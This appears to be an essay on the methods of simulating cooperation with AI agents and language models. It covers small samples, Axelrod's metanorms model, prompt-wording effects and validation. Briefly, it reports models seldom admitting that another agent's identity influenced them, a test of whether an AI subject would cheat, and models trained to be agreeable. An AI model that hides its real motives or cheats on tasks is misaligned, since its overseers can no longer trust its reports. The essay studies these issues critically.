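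A proxy for intelligence can also partly measure the trait it is supposed to predict. People who compare answers on Chatbot Arena choose the ones they like, and they may like a considerate tone. A model's ranking could then correlate with cooperation partly because it reflects agreeableness as well as ability.

Combining measures of empathy could confuse perspective-taking, which E measures, with concern, which α measures. Including a word in a prompt doesn't guarantee either one, because the model has to interpret the word. Before pooling results, researchers would have to measure several proxies in the same agents and check how closely they agree.

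### What eight models can tell us

Even with a single proxy, a small sample can leave the question open. Yadav and colleagues write that capability does not predict cooperation, but their correlation of r = 0.16 (p = 0.71) comes from only eight models. If capability and cooperation were unrelated, samples of eight would show a correlation at least this far from zero about 71% of the time. This is not the probability that they are unrelated.

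A confidence interval shows how much the data leave open. The standard method converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which is about 0.161 here. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, so it is 1/√5, or about 0.447. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range for z from −0.715 to 1.038. Converted back into correlations, the 95% interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78. The results are therefore compatible with more capable models doing much worse at this task, and also with their doing much better.

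A correlation across eight models would have to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 300 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.16.

Yadav and colleagues ran each model five times, which makes each model's average more precise, but the sample is still only eight models. The eight are also not fully independent, since several come from the same developers and may share much of their training. The study is much better evidence that a more capable model can be the worse teammate, since one pair, o3 and o3-mini, is enough to show this.

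### A norm that did not last

Running a simulation more times can also overturn a result that seemed secure. In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod published an influential model of how a group enforces a norm against defection. Each of 20 agents gets regular chances to defect. Defecting earns the agent 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. Each of the others sees the defection with probability S, which varies at random from one chance to the next. Any agent that sees it can give up 2 points to take 9 from the defector.

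Every agent inherits two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defects when S is lower than its boldness, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After four rounds, agents with unusually high scores leave two offspring and those with unusually low scores leave none.

Punishing others lowers an agent's own score, so vengefulness dies out and the norm collapses. Axelrod therefore added a metanorm, under which agents also punish anyone who sees a defection and ignores it. The norm became established in all five runs of 100 generations. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

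Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations, the norm was nearly always in place, as Axelrod had found. Later it usually collapsed. They then changed one feature at a time, in simulations of up to 200,000 generations:

| Change to the metanorms model | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
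| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | Collapsed much sooner and seldom recovered |
| Cost and severity of metanorm punishments cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly |
| Agents reproduce by winning contests between random pairs | Collapsed quickly in almost every run |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost every run |

The last result is the strangest, because a greater temptation to defect protected the norm. Galan and Izquierdo explain it with a simplified mathematical version of the game. When everyone punishes, a defector gains 3 points while the others lose 1, which puts it 4 ahead of them. It can expect to lose 19 × 9 × S, or 171S, in punishments, while each of the others spends 2S on punishing it. Defecting therefore puts an agent ahead only if

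4 > 169S,

that is, if S is below about 0.024.

Agents then defect only when they are very unlikely to be seen. But someone who ignores such a defection is also unlikely to be seen, so they have little reason to punish it. In the model, ignoring a defection has an expected loss of about 2.6 points, barely more than the 2 points saved by not punishing. If boldness drifts slightly lower, forgiving agents do better than vengeful ones, and the norm collapses. When defecting earns 10 points, agents take bigger risks, so their defections are more likely to be seen. The expected loss from ignoring one rises to about 7 points, so agents keep punishing.

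Galan and Izquierdo address the objection that no real society keeps the same rules for a million generations. They reply that the model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, and that preventing a collapse is different from delaying it. In the long run, the favourable start that Axelrod required makes no difference. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that this depends on mutation, because without it a population whose members all had the same strategy would never change.

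The other changes weaken Axelrod's conclusion more, because two of them made the norm collapse quickly. His payoffs were also extreme, since an agent could gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo do not blame Axelrod, who lacked the computing power to check this in 1986.

Later researchers have less of an excuse for doing so few runs, though many runs are still expensive with language models. Four runs per setting, as in Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer society, can show that an outcome is possible but are too few to show how often it happens. Emergence AI argues for longer runs instead. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the company compares ordinary short tests to exams and its simulated towns to real-world observation. Longer runs give slow changes time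 to appear, but a single long run still can't show what usually happens. The towns also receive live news and weather, which makes a run harder to repeat exactly.

### How intelligent to make the agents

Modellers disagree about how much ability to give simulated agents. Some prefer simple agents because their results are easier to trace to a cause, while others think agents need fairly sophisticated abilities to produce anything relevant to society. Results from simple agents can also mislead. Fioretti notes that in some models where traders with no memory or thought produce efficient markets, the most impressive results came from hidden constraints.

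Fioretti compared different behaviours within a single model of predators and prey. Left to its basic rules, the simulation nearly always ends with the predators extinct, often along with the prey. He changed how the animals decide whether to reproduce and ran each version 1,000 times, treating the survival of both species as a sign of collective intelligence. These are some of the results:

| Behaviour | Runs in which both species survived |
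|---|---|
| Basic rules | 0.3% |
| Predators breed in proportion to the share of prey | 21.9% |
| Predators stop breeding when they outnumber prey | 96.7% |
| Prey stop breeding when they outnumber predators | 0.1% |
| Predators foresee extinction and kill themselves | 0% |
| Predators breed according to the recent trend in prey numbers | 91.6% |
| Prey breed according to the recent trend in predator numbers | 0% |
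| Both species follow each other's recent trends | 79.7% |

Fioretti concludes that fairly simple agents generally work best, and that a modest ability to extrapolate makes a large difference. The table is weaker evidence that too much foresight is harmful. The predators with the most foresight die out because the rules make them kill themselves when either population grows ten times faster than the other. A better planner might eat less or have fewer young. The predators that stop breeding also detect the danger, and with them both species nearly always survive.

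These rules change more than intelligence. The restrained predators give up an immediate advantage for the good of their group, so their success may come as much from cooperation as from understanding. It also matters whether an agent is predator or prey, since following trends works for predators but not for prey. To isolate the effect of ability, a modeller would have to keep the agents' goals fixed, add one skill at a time, and let the agents choose how to use it.

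Even the measure of success is debatable. When both species followed trends and survived, the predators grew on average from 50 to about 49,500 and the prey from 100 to about 7,450. Fioretti says the model cannot settle whether such growth is a form of collective intelligence. An economist might welcome it, while an environmentalist would expect a crash.

### When wording changes the result

Agents simulated with language models are far more detailed than Fioretti's predators, and irrelevant details have far more ways to affect the result. Ye and colleagues had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to be strategic and maximise their own payoff. Agents cooperated 76 percentage points less when they received this description as a bulleted list than when they received it as ordinary prose. The same change made a difference of about 77 points for Claude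 Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 was also 76 points, so formatting alone can produce an effect as large as one attributed to reasoning. This does not show that wording caused their result, because the models and games were different. Testing only one model can also miss the problem, since anyone who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that formatting hardly matters.

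Some sensitivity to a simulation's setup is harmless. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social-media users and found that changing who was connected to whom altered how much users interacted with their own side. Connections ought to affect behavior, so the difference shows where a result applies. But if a result changes when the prompt uses bullet points instead of prose, it may be an effect of the prompt.

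Comparisons between models may be more robust than the figures for any one model. Cassel and colleagues asked models to design experiments on AI subjects. The models added more protections when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same.

### Familiar games and identical players

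Famous games appear in language models' training data, which also makes simulations harder to check. Larooij and Törnberg (2026), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, warn that when a simulation reproduces a well-known social pattern, the model may just be repeating published research it was trained on. To check for this in a prisoner's dilemma, researchers could keep the familiar story but change the payoffs so that cooperating is always best for the player. A model playing only for its own payoff that still defected would probably be repeating the textbook answer.

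Many simulated societies, including Yadav and colleagues' companies, consist of copies of one model. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that language models tend to act as an "average persona", with too little variety to represent a complex society. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a two-player game. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the opponent's. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17.

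This lack of variety matters for cooperation because a few unusual people can change a group, and a society of near-identical agents could miss their effect. For example, one stubborn free-rider may discourage everyone else, or one person willing to punish may keep the others contributing.

Giving the agents different characters to play does not necessarily solve the problem. *AI Agents Are Not (Yet) a Panacea for Social Simulation (2026)* criticises researchers for treating believable conversations as evidence that a simulated group behaves realistically. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies and found that 15 relied only on subjective judgements of this kind, in some cases made by a language model.

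Developers also train chatbots to please their users, which Anthis and colleagues warn can make simulated people unrealistically agreeable. They cite a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than human players and, unlike them, became even more trusting when told to trust the other player. In studies of prosocial behaviour, differences in training could therefore look like differences in intelligence.

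### Behaviour without a clear motive

Some of these objections matter less if the question is how AI agents themselves behave. A company that plans to use ten copies of one model doesn't need them to be as varied as ten people. It still needs to know why they cooperate and whether their cooperation depends on the wording of a prompt, since an agent that helps only because its instructions mention teamwork may stop when those instructions change.

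The agents' explanations don't settle the matter. When Claude dealt with another Claude in Cassel and colleagues' study, it acknowledged being influenced by the other agent's identity in 10% of cases, denied it in 3%, and usually didn't mention it. For every model except Kimi, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning.

Instructions can influence a model's behavior more than any general regard for others. In experiments that gave an AI subject an impossible task, models added protections in only 3% of cases when the purpose was to see whether the subject would cheat, compared with 33% when it was to measure emotional instability and 43% when the user was just curious to watch the subject spiral. Averaging these rates would hide most of what determined whether the models helped.

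### The case for simulating anyway

Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can overcome these problems, and that language models already predict people well in some settings. In the largest test they describe, GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. In another, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and had a language model simulate each person from the transcript. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

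This is good evidence that language models can predict individual answers and the average effects of experiments. It is weaker evidence about societies, where small errors can build up as agents respond to one another. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, in which finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. Larooij and Törnberg are more sceptical but also think simulations can help develop early ideas.

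Ye and colleagues agree that every research method is sensitive to its design, but point out that other fields have ways to deal with this, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable assumptions. Simulations of this kind have no such standard yet. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* likewise finds no consensus on how to validate them and calls for shared benchmarks and open data.

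Cost is a more practical objection. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a modest simulation with 100 agents would have cost about $5 per run at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs and would have cost $5,000. With the more capable GPT-4.1, each run would have cost $100. Ye and colleagues suggest that researchers with a limited budget check the details most likely to affect their claim and say which ones they did not check.

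### Carrying a result into the world

Agreement between different types of model is better evidence than more runs of one, because their weaknesses differ. Algebra shows that selfish agents in repeated games can have reason to cooperate if they are likely enough to meet again. Proto and colleagues' participants cooperated more when another round was likelier, and Weis and colleagues' networks learned to cooperate with no concern for each other. The algebra ignores mistakes and the participants had human social drives, but the networks made mistakes and had no such drives, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain all three results. Agreement among several chatbots is weaker evidence, since they learned from much of the same text.

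Researchers should also observe the proposed mechanism and test what happens when they block it. Proto and colleagues found that people who scored low on a matrices test made more mistakes in following their strategies. If those mistakes cause cooperation to break down, an on-screen reminder of each player's chosen strategy should narrow the gap in cooperation between low and high scorers. If the gap stayed the same, some other difference between the groups would be a better explanation.

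The most direct test is to write down a prediction and check it outside the simulation. In Yadav and colleagues' simulated company, paying agents to share information nearly tripled o3's output. A real company could give a random half of its AI agent teams credit for sharing, then compare how much useful work each half finished in a month. The simulation left out communication costs and limits on how many messages agents can handle, so in a real office payment might help less or might produce too many unneeded messages. The company would also have to repeat the test after changing models, since even a bulleted list can greatly change one model's behaviour and barely affect another's.
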